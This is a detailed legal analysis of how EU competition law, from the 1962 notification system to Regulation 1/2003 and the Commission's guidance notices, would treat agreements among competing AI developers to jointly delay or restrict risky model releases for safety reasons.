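# Legal certainty for joint AI safety agreements under EU competition law

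## What firms risk when they judge an agreement for themselves

European Union competition law prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition, but exempts those that meet four conditions. Until 2004, a company could ask the European Commission, the EU's executive and main competition enforcer, to exempt an agreement. Since May 2004, companies have had to judge for themselves whether an agreement is lawful, which is called self-assessment, and they bear the risk of being wrong. The Commission can still reassure individual companies in a few ways, which differ a good deal in what they protect a company against.

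Those differences now matter to developers of advanced AI. A joint AI safety agreement is any arrangement between competing developers meant to reduce risks from their models. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists forms that range from shared safety testing to a joint pause in development. Suppose three developers agree not to release any model that could give real help in making a biological weapon until all three have tested safeguards against that use. Each gives up the chance to reach the market first, and customers wait longer for a better product, so a competition lawyer would see an agreement between rivals to limit output.

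In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked the AI industry to slow down. He also asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that competitors could discuss safety without the talks creating legal problems, as Constantin reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026). Such a waiver would cover only American law. Constantin pointed out that the EU cannot grant one because it abolished individual exemptions in 2004. Felstead, who writes mainly about American law, argues that the mere possibility of antitrust action may deter developers from working together on safety, even if their fears have little basis.

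### Why EU law reaches developers based elsewhere

Having headquarters outside the EU gives the largest AI developers little protection from EU competition law. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, accepts either of two grounds for applying it to foreign companies (Linklaters, 2017, on the *Intel* judgment). The implementation test, from the *Wood Pulp* cartel case, is met if the parties carry out their agreement in the EU. The qualified effects test is met if their conduct has foreseeable, immediate and substantial effects there.

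*Intel* shows how far the effects test can reach. Intel, an American company, made processors in Taiwan and sold them outside the EU to Lenovo, a Chinese computer maker, under agreements concluded in China. Some of the finished computers were sold in the EU, and according to Wolters Kluwer's *Major victory for Intel as CJEU sends case back to General Court*, that was enough for EU competition law to apply. Competition Bulletin (2017) noted that the Court of Justice had never before endorsed the effects test, although the lower General Court had. The case concerned abuse of a dominant position, a separate prohibition, but the reasoning on jurisdiction does not depend on that. If the three developers in the example sold access to their models directly to European customers, they would have a much closer link to the EU market than Intel had through Lenovo, and would struggle to argue that a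 joint delay had no substantial effect there.

### What Article 101 prohibits and what it exempts

Article 101(1) of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* prohibits agreements between firms that may affect trade between member states and have the object or effect of restricting competition. Its examples include agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment", which comes close to describing an agreement to slow down AI.

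The European Commission's *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101* (2023), which cover cooperation between competitors, define an agreement as any concurrence of wills to cooperate, so the parties need not have signed anything. The prohibition also extends to concerted practices, in which firms reach no agreement but knowingly substitute practical cooperation for the risks of competition. It applies to any entity engaged in an economic activity, whatever its legal status or funding, so a developer with a charitable parent or a public-benefit mission is subject to it like any other.

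An agreement restricts competition *by object* if its content, aims and context reveal so much harm to competition that an authority need not examine its effects. Price-fixing is the standard case. Courts have to interpret this category strictly, and the parties can point to the benefits of their agreement as part of its context. But an authority does not have to show that the parties intended any harm, and the European Commission notes that it may treat a type of agreement as a restriction by object even if it has never done so before. This rule is awkward for AI safety agreements, which have little precedent of any kind.

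An agreement restricts competition *by effect* if it has, or is likely to have, an appreciable adverse impact on price, output, quality, variety or innovation. To establish this, an authority compares the market with how it would have looked without the agreement. The prohibition generally does not apply to firms whose combined share is 10% or less in every affected market, unless the agreement restricts competition by object.

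A restrictive agreement is still lawful if it meets all four conditions of Article 101(3):

1. It must produce efficiency gains, for instance by improving production or promoting technical or economic progress.
2. Its restrictions must be indispensable to those gains.
3. Consumers, meaning the parties' customers and subsequent purchasers, must receive a fair share of the benefits.
4. It must not allow the parties to eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products in question.

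If an agreement breaches Article 101(1) and fails any of these conditions, Article 101(2) makes it automatically void. Government encouragement, such as a minister urging developers to agree on a pause, does not change this. The European Commission accepts government involvement as a defence only where national law requires the conduct or leaves the firms no room to compete, and the courts have interpreted even that defence narrowly.

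### Who enforces the prohibition, and who has to prove what

The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 1/2003* (2003) sets out the enforcement rules and refers to Article 101 by its old number, 81. Three kinds of body apply the prohibition. The Commission can order firms to end an infringement, impose interim measures in urgent cases and levy fines. National competition authorities have similar powers under Article 5 of the regulation. National courts apply Article 101 in disputes between private parties, such as when a firm sues over a broken contract or a customer seeks damages.

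The Commission ranks above national authorities and national courts in some respects. When it opens formal proceedings, national authorities lose their competence over the case. Once it has adopted a decision on an agreement, Article 16 bars national authorities and courts from ruling against it. Where the Commission has not acted, any of the three may take up the matter, and a customer or rival with a legitimate interest can lodge a complaint to prompt the Commission to act. If one national authority is already handling a case, the others may suspend theirs but need not.

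Under Article 2, whoever alleges an infringement must prove that the agreement restricts competition, and a firm that relies on the exemption must prove that its agreement meets the four conditions. These rules apply before the Commission, a national authority or a court. Once an authority has shown that the three developers in the example restricted competition, the developers must prove that the delay produced enough benefit, that nothing less restrictive would have achieved it, and that the agreement meets the remaining conditions.

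In its *Commission Notice on informal guidance relating to novel or unresolved questions* (2022), the European Commission concludes that firms can reliably assess their agreements under Article 101 in the vast majority of cases. It reasons that they are close to the facts and can draw on ample case law, guidelines and block exemptions, which are regulations that exempt whole categories of agreements. This conclusion seems fair for a distribution contract or an ordinary research venture. It is less convincing for an agreement with no close precedent, and the Commission concedes in the notice that novel questions can leave firms genuinely uncertain.

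### Five separate risks

A company that asks for legal certainty may be worried about a fine from the Commission, a fine from a national authority, a contract it cannot enforce, a claim for damages, or an authority that later changes its mind. Reassurance about one of these risks may not reduce the others.

Under Article 23 of Regulation 1/2003, **the Commission can fine each participating firm** up to 10% of its total worldwide turnover in the preceding business year, including sales unrelated to the agreement. Since competition law treats a parent and the companies it controls as one firm, a developer inside a large group could face a ceiling based on the group's turnover. For a group with sales of €300 billion, the ceiling would be €30 billion. Actual fines depend on the gravity and duration of the infringement, and the Commission can impose one only if the firm acted intentionally or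 negligently. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, but for a continuing infringement the period starts only when the infringement ends. Investigative steps restart the period, up to a general limit of ten years. Developers that kept to an unlawful pause for three years would therefore stay exposed to a fine for at least five more.

National authorities can impose fines or any other penalty that their own law provides. Some national laws also punish individuals, and Article 12 of the regulation restricts the use of shared evidence to impose sanctions on people, including prison sentences. An executive might reasonably worry more about a personal penalty than about the company's fine.

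Good-faith reliance on advice is a weak defence. In 1994, a group of 31 freight companies in Austria formed a joint rate-setting body. The Austrian Cartel Court declared it a minor cartel under Austrian law in 1996, and a specialist law firm advised that the law did not prohibit it. When the Austrian competition authority later pursued the companies, a court in Vienna found that they were not at fault. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that reasoning in its *Judgment in Case C-681/11* (2013), known as *Schenker*. Unless the competent authority gave it precise assurances, a firm cannot plead that it legitimately expected its conduct to be lawful. Neither a lawyer nor a national authority can give such assurances. A national authority may decide that it has no grounds to act, but it has no power to declare that an agreement complies with EU law.

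After *Schenker*, a firm cannot count on individual guidance from a national authority to save it from a fine under EU law. European Law Blog's *The principle of fault in EU competition law* (2013) described the ruling as apparently "the final nail in the coffin" for such guidance. That was a little too strong, since the Commission's 2022 notice leaves national authorities free to offer guidance under their own rules.

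**An unenforceable contract.** Under Article 101(2), a prohibited agreement is void without any decision by an authority. For a safety agreement this may be the most damaging of the five risks, because each developer's willingness to wait depends on the others waiting too. If one of the three releases its model early and the others sue, it can argue that the contract was void from the start. It would have to prove that the agreement restricted competition, and the others would then have to prove that the agreement met all four conditions of the exemption. Validity can also lapse. Under the Commission's 2004 guidelines on the exemption, a restrictive agreement is valid only "for as long as" it meets the conditions.

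A firm that misjudges an agreement may face **a damages claim**. The Court of Justice recognises that people harmed by a breach of competition law have a right to compensation. An early Commission proposal sought to make claims easier, and PYMNTS reported at the time that consumers seldom succeeded in practice. In 2014, the EU adopted a directive that helps claimants obtain evidence. Public bodies can sue too. In Case C-199/11 (2012), the Court allowed the Commission to ask a national court for compensation from cartel members for the EU's own losses.

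Private claimants can also move faster than any authority. On 20 September 2026, eight days after Constantin's report on Amodei and Altman, *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google și SpaceXAI, date în judecată* (Teșcan, 2026) reported that the four developers faced a lawsuit accusing them of an illegal understanding to slow AI development. *For once, Big Tech agreed on something* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the suit treats their public agreement to slow down as a pact to shortchange paying customers. The case shows that public statements about safety can draw a lawsuit within days, although it rests on US antitrust law and so does not show how a European court would rule.

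An authority that sees no problem with an agreement today may see one in two years, because the facts or its policy have changed. In its 2022 notice, the European Commission reserves the right to re-examine an agreement on which it has given guidance, and to withdraw that guidance if the public interest requires. Even without a fine, an order to end the agreement would undo an arrangement the developers had planned around.

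It is not clear that EU competition enforcers currently favour a pause. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reported in September 2026 that Europe's top antitrust enforcer had raised concerns about the need to regulate AI companies. Judging by the headline, the official also sees competition between developers as a source of safety. A senior US official was more open and said that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem.

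### The forms that reassurance can take

A *comfort letter* is an administrative letter in which the Commission tells firms that it sees no reason to act against their agreement. It sent such letters under the pre-2004 notification system and again during the COVID-19 pandemic. A *guidance letter* is a published, non-binding letter on a novel or unresolved question, which the Commission may issue under its 2004 notice or the 2022 notice that replaced it. A *finding of inapplicability* is a formal Commission decision, under Article 10 of Regulation 1/2003, that the prohibition does not apply to an agreement. National authorities and courts may disregard a guidance letter, but they may not contradict a finding of inapplicability, because it is a decision.

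## 1962 to 2004: notification, exemption decisions and the first comfort letters

The EEC Council's *Regulation No 17* (1962) set out the procedure by which firms asked the Commission to approve their agreements. It governed competition enforcement in the European Economic Community, the EU's forerunner, and later in the EU itself. Article 101 was Article 85 of the treaty in 1962 and became Article 81 in 1999, with almost the same wording.

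The treaty's negotiators had disagreed about whether an agreement that met the exemption conditions should be lawful automatically, as in French law, or void until a public authority approved it, as under the German rule for agreements between competitors. They settled on wording that allowed either system and left the choice to the Council, which opted for approval. The European Commission's *White Paper on Modernisation of the Rules Implementing Articles 85 and 86* (1999) says the Council did so because the Commission knew little about markets and wanted information, the six member states had very different competition laws or none, and businesses could not yet tell what the exemption conditions meant.

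### How a firm notified an agreement

Notification meant sending an agreement to the Commission. It was voluntary, but the Commission could not exempt an agreement without it. *Regulation No 27 of the Commission* prescribed a form for notification and allowed one party to file without the others.

The firm could ask for a *negative clearance*, an *individual exemption* or, as often happened, both. In a negative clearance, the Commission certified that, on the facts it had, it saw no grounds to act against the agreement under Article 101(1). This suited an agreement that arguably did not restrict competition. In an individual exemption, the Commission decided that the agreement did restrict competition but met the four conditions of Article 101(3). The three developers' agreement to hold back risky models would almost certainly have needed an exemption, since it limits what each of them may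 sell.

The Commission then had to send copies to the national authorities, publish a summary so that rivals and customers could comment, and consult a committee of national officials on a draft before it could adopt and publish its decision. By 1999 it had to publish the summary and the decision in eleven languages.

Articles 6 and 8 of the regulation limited exemptions. An exemption could not cover any period before notification. It ran for a fixed, renewable term and could carry conditions. The Commission could revoke it if the underlying facts changed, and could do so retroactively if the firm had supplied incorrect information, broken an obligation or abused the exemption.

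Only the Commission could grant an exemption, subject to review by the Court of Justice. The EEC Council gave the Commission this sole power in Article 9 so that the exemption would develop in the same way across the Community. National authorities and courts could still apply the prohibition, so a national court could find that an agreement restricted competition, but it could not decide that the benefits outweighed the harm.

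A few kinds of agreement did not need notification, and the Commission could backdate exemptions for them. They included agreements whose sole object was to develop common standards, or to carry out joint research whose results every party could use. An agreement between AI developers only to write shared testing standards might have qualified.

Notification also protected firms while they waited. Under Article 15(5), the Commission could not fine a firm for anything it did between notifying and receiving a decision on the exemption, as long as it stayed within the activity it had described. The Commission could end this immunity by telling the firm that, after a preliminary examination, it considered the agreement prohibited and an exemption unjustified, but it rarely did so. Notification was therefore very attractive to cautious firms, which could obtain immunity from the largest fines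 by filing a form.

### The backlog and the first comfort letters

Firms notified so many agreements that by 1967, four years after the system had begun to operate, the European Commission had 37,450 cases waiting. Most must have been agreements that already existed when the regulation came into force, since the Commission later told the European Court of Justice that it had received 32,017 notifications of such agreements within the deadline. According to the judgment in *Procureur de la République v Giry and Guerlain* (1980), which gives this figure, the Commission had closed 30,840 of those files.

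The Commission could not have dealt with every notified agreement by formal decision. It first reduced the number of agreements that firms needed to notify, by issuing notices that explained which ones were harmless and block exemptions for common types of contract. From the early 1970s, it also replaced most decisions with comfort letters. These were short letters, signed by a director in its competition department, telling the firm either that its agreement fell outside the prohibition or that it qualified for exemption. The Commission usually published nothing beforehand and did not formally consult national officials. It later added a question to the notification form about whether the firm would be satisfied with a comfort letter.

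By the late 1990s, a letter had become the normal outcome of a notification. The Commission was sending 150 to 200 letters a year, and it closed over 90% of notifications informally, either with a letter or by shelving the file. Formal decisions of every kind made up only 6% of the cases it closed between 1988 and 1998. More than half of its formal decisions in recent years had rejected complaints, so a firm that notified an agreement had little chance of getting an exemption decision.

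### What a comfort letter was worth in court

On 10 July 1980, the Court of Justice ruled on the legal weight of comfort letters in several cases involving perfume manufacturers that sold only through retailers they had approved. The Commission had written to the manufacturers that it saw no need to act.

In the *Guerlain* cases, French prosecutors had charged managers at Guerlain, Rochas, Lanvin and Ricci with refusing to sell to retailers. The managers argued that letters from the Commission had authorised their distribution systems, and that EU law took precedence over the French rule. The European Court of Justice held that the letters were neither negative clearances nor exemptions, because the Commission had sent them without the publication that the regulation required. They gave the Commission's opinion, based on the facts it had. A national court could take that opinion into account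 as one of the facts of the case, but was free to reach a different conclusion. The letters also did not prevent France from applying its own stricter law.

In *Marty v Estée Lauder*, a retailer sued for delivery of an order and for damages after Estée Lauder refused to supply it. The Court held that the comfort letter to Estée Lauder did not stop a national court from deciding such a claim. It also held that closing a file with a comfort letter was not the opening of a formal procedure, the step that removed a case from national authorities.

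In *Lancôme*, the manufacturer went to a Dutch court to stop two retail chains from selling its products, and the chains replied that its distribution agreements were partly void. Lancôme relied on a comfort letter the Commission had sent in 1974. If the parties to an agreement from before the regulation had notified it in time, national courts had to enforce it until the Commission took a decision. The Court held that a comfort letter ended this protection, because the Commission had finished with the case and national courts no longer had any reason to wait. A firm with a favourable letter was therefore worse off on this point than one that had received no reply, which firms can hardly have expected.

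The Commission's monopoly on exemptions created a further difficulty for a firm whose letter stated that its agreement qualified for one. A judge who thought the agreement did not restrict competition could rule that way, with the letter as support. But a judge who thought it did could neither treat the letter as an exemption nor grant one. The court could suspend the case and ask the Commission for information, which meant further delay. Comfort letters were therefore least reliable for agreements that clearly restricted competition and relied on their benefits to qualify for exemption, as an agreement to delay AI models would.

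### Which of the five risks notification removed

The protection depended on how far a firm got in the procedure. The table covers agreements made after the regulation came into force.

| Risk | Notification pending | Comfort letter | Exemption decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission fine | Removed for the conduct described, unless the Commission withdrew immunity | Very unlikely in practice | Removed while the parties kept to its terms |
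| National fine | Remained until the Commission opened a procedure | Remained | Removed under Article 101 |
| Unenforceable contract | Remained, since no national court could exempt the agreement | Remained, though a court could consider the letter | Removed from the date the exemption took effect |
| Damages claim | Remained, though a court might wait for the Commission | Remained, though a court could consider the letter | Removed from the date the exemption took effect |
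| Change of mind | Remained | Remained, and the regulation set no limits on reopening a file | Limited to fixed grounds until the exemption expired |

An exemption decision resolved nearly all of a cautious firm's legal concerns because it was valid against everyone throughout the Community, although a rival could challenge it in court and it eventually expired. But very few firms received one. If the three developers had notified their agreement in 1995, they could have expected a comfort letter at best. The letter would have made a Commission fine very unlikely. It would not have helped much if one of them had released its model early, because a national court might still have found the agreement void or waited for the Commission to decide.

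### The case for abolition

In its April 1999 White Paper, the European Commission proposed to abolish notification. Agreements that met the four conditions would be lawful from the day the parties signed them, without any decision, and national authorities and courts would be able to apply the exemption themselves.

The Commission's main argument against notification was that it used up the resources needed to fight cartels. Between 1988 and 1998, notifications made up 58% of the Commission's new cases, complaints 29%, and investigations it had started itself 13%. It had about 153 officials working on restrictive agreements, abuses of dominance and mergers, compared with about 1,222 in the member states, although it warned that such figures were hard to compare. The Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body, had predicted in 1961 that compulsory notification would overwhelm the Commission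 with paperwork.

The Commission also learned little from notifications, because firms that fix prices do not report it. In more than 35 years, it had prohibited a notified agreement only nine times without a complaint from a third party. Alexander Schaub, the head of its competition department, cited the same figure at a conference in Frankfurt in July 1999 (Frankfurter Institut, *Perspektiven des Europäischen Kartellrechts*, 1999).

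This figure is good evidence that notification did not uncover cartels, but weaker evidence that the procedure achieved nothing. Firms mostly notified agreements that they believed they could defend, so one would expect few prohibitions. The Commission could also obtain changes without prohibiting anything. For instance, before it sent its letter to Lancôme, the company amended its agreements to let approved retailers in different member states trade with each other.

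Some firms also used notification tactically. If a national court or authority was examining an agreement, the parties could halt the national case by notifying the agreement to the Commission. The law firm WilmerHale (2002) described companies that notified merely to suspend or delay national investigations, and noted that the Commission recognised that centralised notification had made the system "almost unworkable".

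The Commission considered reforming the notification system instead. Sharing the power to exempt with national authorities would have redistributed notifications without reducing their number, and each national decision would have applied in only one country. The Commission could also have simplified its procedures, but it expected faster decisions to encourage firms to notify even more agreements. Enlargement was likely to bring the EU to more than 20 members, and the Commission thought no central office could then examine thousands of agreements one by one.

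The Commission argued that firms would lose little legal certainty and might even gain some. Nearly four decades of decisions and judgments had clarified the law, it said, and it planned broader block exemptions. Firms could also enforce their contracts at once instead of waiting for a decision, which it seldom issued. It accepted that they would take on "added responsibility" and lose their immunity from fines. For new questions, it proposed to adopt positive decisions in exceptional cases, on grounds of general interest.

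This argument is fairly strong for firms with ordinary agreements, which had been paying lawyers to prepare notifications and getting a non-binding letter in return. It is weaker for agreements without a close precedent.

### What the critics feared

Many German critics worried more about the prohibition itself than about firms' certainty. In the foreword to the Frankfurter Institut volume, Gert Dahlmanns asked whether this was a Trojan White Paper. He reported the argument that firms could continue unlawful agreements indefinitely once they no longer had to notify them, and that businesses and the public would gradually come to accept this. Critics also doubted that so many authorities and courts would apply the law consistently. Möschel (1999), in *Europäische Wettbewerbspolitik auf Abwegen* ("European competition policy astray"), asked how the plan would affect the protection of competition.

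According to Dahlmanns, however, industry no longer considered the existing procedure fit for purpose because it increasingly produced legal uncertainty, which could hold back investment.

In *Modernisation of EC Competition Law* (1999), UNICE, the European federation of industry and employers, made the strongest plea for certainty. It welcomed an end to mass notification and partly blamed the backlog on the Commission, whose broad interpretation of the prohibition had made firms feel obliged to notify. But it thought the White Paper neglected agreements in the grey area outside the block exemptions. Firms needed to know that a hostile competitor, another authority or a partner trying to "renegotiate or renege on a deal" could not overturn their plans. UNICE feared that some would otherwise not invest in the EU.

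UNICE wanted a quick, voluntary procedure for large investments, irrevocable transfers of know-how and borderline cases, but did not ask the Commission to keep the old system. The Commission or a national authority would decide by a clear deadline, based on the information the parties supplied, and its decision would bind national courts throughout the EU. In another paper, UNICE asked for such decisions wherever there was "an objective need for certainty". Developers planning a joint delay could argue strongly that they have such a need.

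The Commission got most of what it wanted in Regulation 1/2003, which ended notification and the immunity from fines that came with it. UNICE had asked for firms to have a right to a binding answer, but the regulation did not grant that right.

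## 2004 to 2019: self-assessment and two instruments that went unused

Regulation 1/2003 took effect on 1 May 2004, and every notification the European Commission had not yet answered lapsed that day. The Commission had adopted its last two exemption decisions shortly before, according to its five-year review, the *Report on the functioning of Regulation 1/2003* (2009). The first, in July 2003, covered the joint sale of commercial rights to the UEFA Champions League, and the second, on 7 April 2004, covered cooperation between Air France and Alitalia. From May 2004, a firm that wanted individual reassurance could hope for a finding of inapplicability under Article 10 of the regulation or a guidance letter under the Commission's 2004 notice. The Commission appears to have issued neither between 2004 and 2019.

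### How the exemption came to apply without a decision

Under Article 1 of the regulation, an agreement that restricts competition is lawful if it meets the conditions of Article 101(3) and unlawful if it does not, "no prior decision to that effect being required" in either case. Articles 5 and 6 gave national competition authorities and courts the power to apply the whole of Article 101, including the exemption that Regulation 17 had reserved for the Commission.

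The status of an agreement therefore depends on the facts, whether or not an authority has looked at it. If the three developers sign an agreement to hold back risky models, it is lawful or void from the day they sign it, even if nobody has told them which. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 81(3) of the Treaty* (2004), the exemption is a defence that a firm raises once someone has challenged its agreement.

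That defence can be hard to establish. In *MasterCard*, the Commission examined a jointly set fee that a shop's bank pays to the cardholder's bank on each card payment. MasterCard argued that the fee balanced costs between the two sides and so increased card use. The Commission checked whether the economic model behind the fee rested on realistic assumptions and whether the fee had in fact produced the benefits. It rejected the defence because MasterCard had no empirical evidence. European Central Bank statistics even indicated that card schemes without such a fee had the highest use per person. Developers who delayed a model to prevent a disaster would struggle to produce such evidence, because the disaster would not occur if the delay worked.

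A defence can also fail although the benefits are real. In *CISAC*, 24 societies that collect royalties for musicians argued that territorial limits in their contracts allowed each of them to license music from around the world. The Commission did not dispute the value of such a service but concluded that the societies could provide it without the limits. (The EU's General Court later annulled part of this decision because the Commission had not proved collusion, which is a separate point.)

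The European Commission said in 2009 that it often did not pursue a case further if the agreement was likely to meet the conditions for exemption, and that many national authorities also closed such cases without a reasoned decision. Detailed analysis of the exemption therefore appeared mainly in decisions that prohibited agreements, and a firm assessing a new kind of agreement had few examples of successful defences to study.

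National courts provided further examples, mostly about distribution. Spanish courts gave numerous judgments on whether exclusive supply contracts between oil companies and petrol stations were void, and Dutch courts heard similar disputes. These contracts were familiar, and a block exemption existed for agreements of that general type, but the parties still litigated their validity. Some respondents to the Commission's 2008 consultation complained that some national courts had too little experience of EU competition law.

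Article 3(2) was a change that clearly helped firms. National competition law may no longer prohibit an agreement that affects trade between member states if the agreement is lawful under Article 101. Before this change, France had been free to apply its own stricter law in the perfume cases of 1980. Member states may still apply stricter rules to the conduct of a single firm, as well as laws that mainly pursue another aim, such as rules against unfair trading.

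### The wording of Article 10

The Commission can make a finding of inapplicability either because the agreement falls outside the prohibition or because it meets the four conditions of the exemption. Article 10 thus covers the grounds for both the old negative clearance and the old individual exemption, but the Council made a finding of inapplicability much harder to obtain than either.

First, the Commission acts "on its own initiative". Firms cannot apply for a finding, and the regulation sets no form or deadline for requesting one. A firm can write to the Commission to suggest a finding, but the Commission has no duty to adopt one, and a firm that received no reply would probably have no decision to challenge in court.

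The public interest of the Community, as the regulation calls the EU, must also require the finding. Recital 14, part of the preamble that courts use to interpret the articles, limits such decisions to "exceptional cases". They are meant to clarify the law and keep its application uniform across the member states, above all for new kinds of agreement that courts and authorities have not yet dealt with. A firm's wish for certainty is therefore not enough, though nothing in the text prevents a finding from benefiting a firm. A joint AI safety agreement would at least be novel in the recital's sense.

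Recital 14 also describes the decision as *declaratory*. An exemption under Regulation 17 changed an agreement's legal position and normally could not take effect from a date before notification. A finding of inapplicability states the agreement's existing position under Article 1, so if the facts have not changed since the parties signed, the Commission's reasoning should also hold for the period before the decision.

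The procedure resembles the old one for exemptions. Once the Commission opens proceedings, national authorities lose their competence over the agreement, and the Commission sends them copies of the most important documents. Under Article 27(4), it must publish a concise summary of the case and of its proposed course of action, and give interested third parties at least one month to comment. Rivals and customers of the three developers could use that month to argue that the delay harmed them. The Commission must then consult the Advisory Committee, made up of officials from the national authorities. It must take the "utmost account" of the committee's opinion but may depart from it. Finally, it publishes the main content of the decision with the names of the parties.

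The regulation sets no time limit for this process. Because the old immunity from fines no longer exists, developers who put their agreement into effect before the Commission finished would do so at their own risk.

### What a finding would protect against

A finding of inapplicability would remove or greatly reduce most of the five risks that worry cautious firms. Article 16 bars national authorities and courts from contradicting the finding, so an authority could not fine the firms under Article 101 for the agreement the Commission had cleared, and a court could not treat the contract as void or award damages for breach of that article. Article 3(2) should stop national authorities from reaching the opposite result through their own competition law on agreements.

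The protection begins before the Commission adopts its decision. A national court must avoid a ruling that would conflict with a decision the Commission is contemplating in proceedings it has opened, and may suspend its own case to do so.

The Commission itself would also be very unlikely to impose a fine, because a formal finding based on accurate facts would seem to be the kind of precise assurance that the Court of Justice required in *Schenker*.

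No other type of Commission decision under the regulation offers this much. In a *commitment decision* under Article 9, the Commission makes firms' promises to address its concerns binding and concludes that it no longer has grounds to act. It does not decide whether the firms broke the law, and recitals 13 and 22 leave national authorities and courts free to decide that.

A finding would still cover the agreement only on the facts the Commission had examined, and those facts could change. For commitment decisions, the Council listed the circumstances in which the Commission may reopen a case, such as a material change in the facts or misleading information from the parties. Article 10 contains no such list. Reading this omission as making a finding permanent would be hard to reconcile with the finding's declaratory nature, because an agreement is exempt only while it meets the four conditions.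 If testing safeguards came to take two weeks instead of six months, a six-month delay would no longer be indispensable, and a national court might conclude that the Commission's finding did not cover the new situation. There is no case law on this point because the Commission has never made such a finding.

The EU courts could also overturn a finding. They can review all Commission decisions under the regulation, so a rival or customer whom the finding affected closely enough could ask them to annul it. A national court that doubted the finding could not disregard it, but Article 16 preserves the court's right to ask the Court of Justice whether the finding was valid. Developers could therefore wait several years after a favourable decision to learn whether it would stand.

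A finding on Article 101 would not settle whether one of the firms had abused a dominant position, although Article 10 allows the Commission to make a separate finding on that. An Article 101 finding also would not bind courts outside the EU, including those in the United States.

### Why national authorities could not fill the gap

A firm that could not get a finding from the Commission could not get one from a national authority either. Under Article 5, a national authority that sees no infringement may decide only that there are "no grounds for action on their part". The European Commission noted in 2009 that such decisions do not bind other enforcers or national courts. A few member states had kept notification systems under their own competition law, but their authorities could exempt an agreement only under national law. On EU law, they could state only that they had no grounds to act.

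The Court of Justice confirmed this limit in 2011 in Case C-375/09, *Tele2 Polska*. The Polish competition authority had investigated the telephone company Telekomunikacja Polska for abuse of a dominant position and found none. A competitor, Tele2 Polska, challenged the outcome, and the Polish courts had to decide whether the authority should have formally declared that the company had not infringed EU law. The Court held that a national authority may not make such a declaration, even if national law requires one. Article 5 lists the decisions available to national authorities, and a finding of no infringement is not among them. The Court reasoned that one authority's finding might prevent the Commission from later establishing an infringement, which would endanger the uniform application of the rules. The case concerned abuse of dominance, but Article 5 applies to agreements in the same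 terms.

The Court relied on the same limit two years later in *Schenker*, when it held that neither a national authority's decision nor a lawyer's advice could excuse a firm from a fine. It allowed national authorities to find an infringement without imposing a fine in exceptional cases, but that case involved firms in a leniency programme, which rewards companies for reporting a cartel. It made no similar allowance for firms that had asked for advice and received the wrong answer.

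These rulings make sense as a way to keep more than 25 national authorities from clearing agreements for the whole EU. But they left the Commission as the only body that could give firms reliable assurance, and it was not giving any at the time.

### The 2004 notice

The Council left the Commission free to give firms informal guidance but did not oblige it to do so. In recital 38, the Council recognised that legal certainty promotes innovation and investment, and that firms might seek such guidance where "novel or unresolved questions" cause genuine uncertainty. In April 2004, the Commission published a notice on informal guidance relating to novel questions, which set out when it might issue a guidance letter.

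A request had to meet three conditions, all of them necessary:

1. The agreement had to raise a legal question that existing law did not answer. The Commission would look at court judgments, its general guidance, its past decisions and its earlier guidance letters.
2. An answer had to appear useful. The Commission would consider how important the goods or services were to consumers, how common the practice was or might become, and how large the investment was for the firms involved.
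3. The Commission had to be able to answer from the information the firm had supplied, without any further fact-finding.

Even then, the Commission would issue a letter only if doing so was compatible with its enforcement priorities. It would not consider hypothetical questions, agreements the parties had already abandoned, or questions similar to those in a case pending before the EU courts. It also excluded any agreement already the subject of proceedings before the Commission, a national authority or a national court. A firm could ask about an agreement it had not yet put into effect, as long as the plans were sufficiently advanced.

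The third condition was a serious obstacle for complicated agreements. To judge whether a joint delay is indispensable, someone has to find out what the developers would otherwise have done and whether a less restrictive measure would work. An official who could not investigate would have to accept the developers' answers or decline to issue a letter.

Requesting a guidance letter also carried risk. The Commission could keep the firm's information and use it in later proceedings, even if the firm withdrew its request, and asking brought no immunity from fines. The Commission would publish any letter it issued, without business secrets, and national authorities and courts could take account of it as they saw fit. The Commission could still investigate the agreement later, particularly after a complaint. It promised to take the letter into account, subject to changes in the facts, the case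 law and its own policy. A guidance letter would thus have carried about as much weight in court as an old comfort letter, and it was much harder to obtain.

The European Commission offered firms with novel agreements some reassurance about fines. In a footnote to its 2009 review, it wrote that its practice was to impose more than symbolic fines only where guidelines, case law or past practice had established that the behaviour was an infringement. It concluded that companies acting under genuine legal uncertainty "are not at risk of being subject to a fine", although the practice it described still allowed symbolic fines. An authority might also dispute that the uncertainty was genuine, and could argue that any agreement between rivals to limit output is a familiar kind of infringement. The practice would not have made a void contract enforceable or stopped a damages claim.

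### What the reviews recorded

In its 2009 review, the European Commission said it had adopted no decisions under Article 10. It had received "very few" approaches for informal guidance (it gave no number), and none "came close" to meeting the conditions. It considered them in effect requests for the individual comfort letters that existed before 2004. In *A Critical Review of the Guidelines on the Application of Article 81(3)*, Petit (2009) described a system "devoid of individual guidance and positive decisions", though he acknowledged that firms had received general guidance.

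In its second review, *Ten Years of Antitrust Enforcement under Regulation 1/2003* (2014), which covered the period to the end of 2013, the European Commission counted 122 decisions, 59 of them on cartels. It listed findings of inapplicability among its powers, but called prohibition decisions and commitment decisions clearly the most relevant tools. For firms assessing their own agreements, it pointed to the general guidance it had issued.

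A third review followed in September 2024. According to the Commission's announcement, carried by IEU Monitoring (2024), the Commission had adopted 225 enforcement decisions since May 2004, each finding an infringement or accepting commitments. This figure does not prove that Article 10 had gone unused, because the Commission might not count a finding of inapplicability as enforcement. But it is consistent with the most direct statement on the point since 2009. Steinvorth (2022) wrote in *European Commission Changes its Policy on Providing Guidance* that the Commission appeared never to have taken a decision under Article 10. That is very probably still true as of late 2026.

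Steinvorth, a competition lawyer, also wrote that firms had "hardly ever" used the option of informal guidance under the 2004 notice, so a few may have done so. The Commission does not appear to have published any guidance letter under that notice before replacing it in 2022.

### Why neither instrument was used

The Commission's explanation in 2009 was that firms did not need individual guidance. Its 2008 public consultation drew 45 submissions from businesses, lawyers and academics. The vast majority praised the new system as more efficient, and firms seemed mostly comfortable assessing their own agreements. Some lawyers reported that clients were not asking for many more formal opinions than before, and businesses said they had not felt the need for formal guidance.

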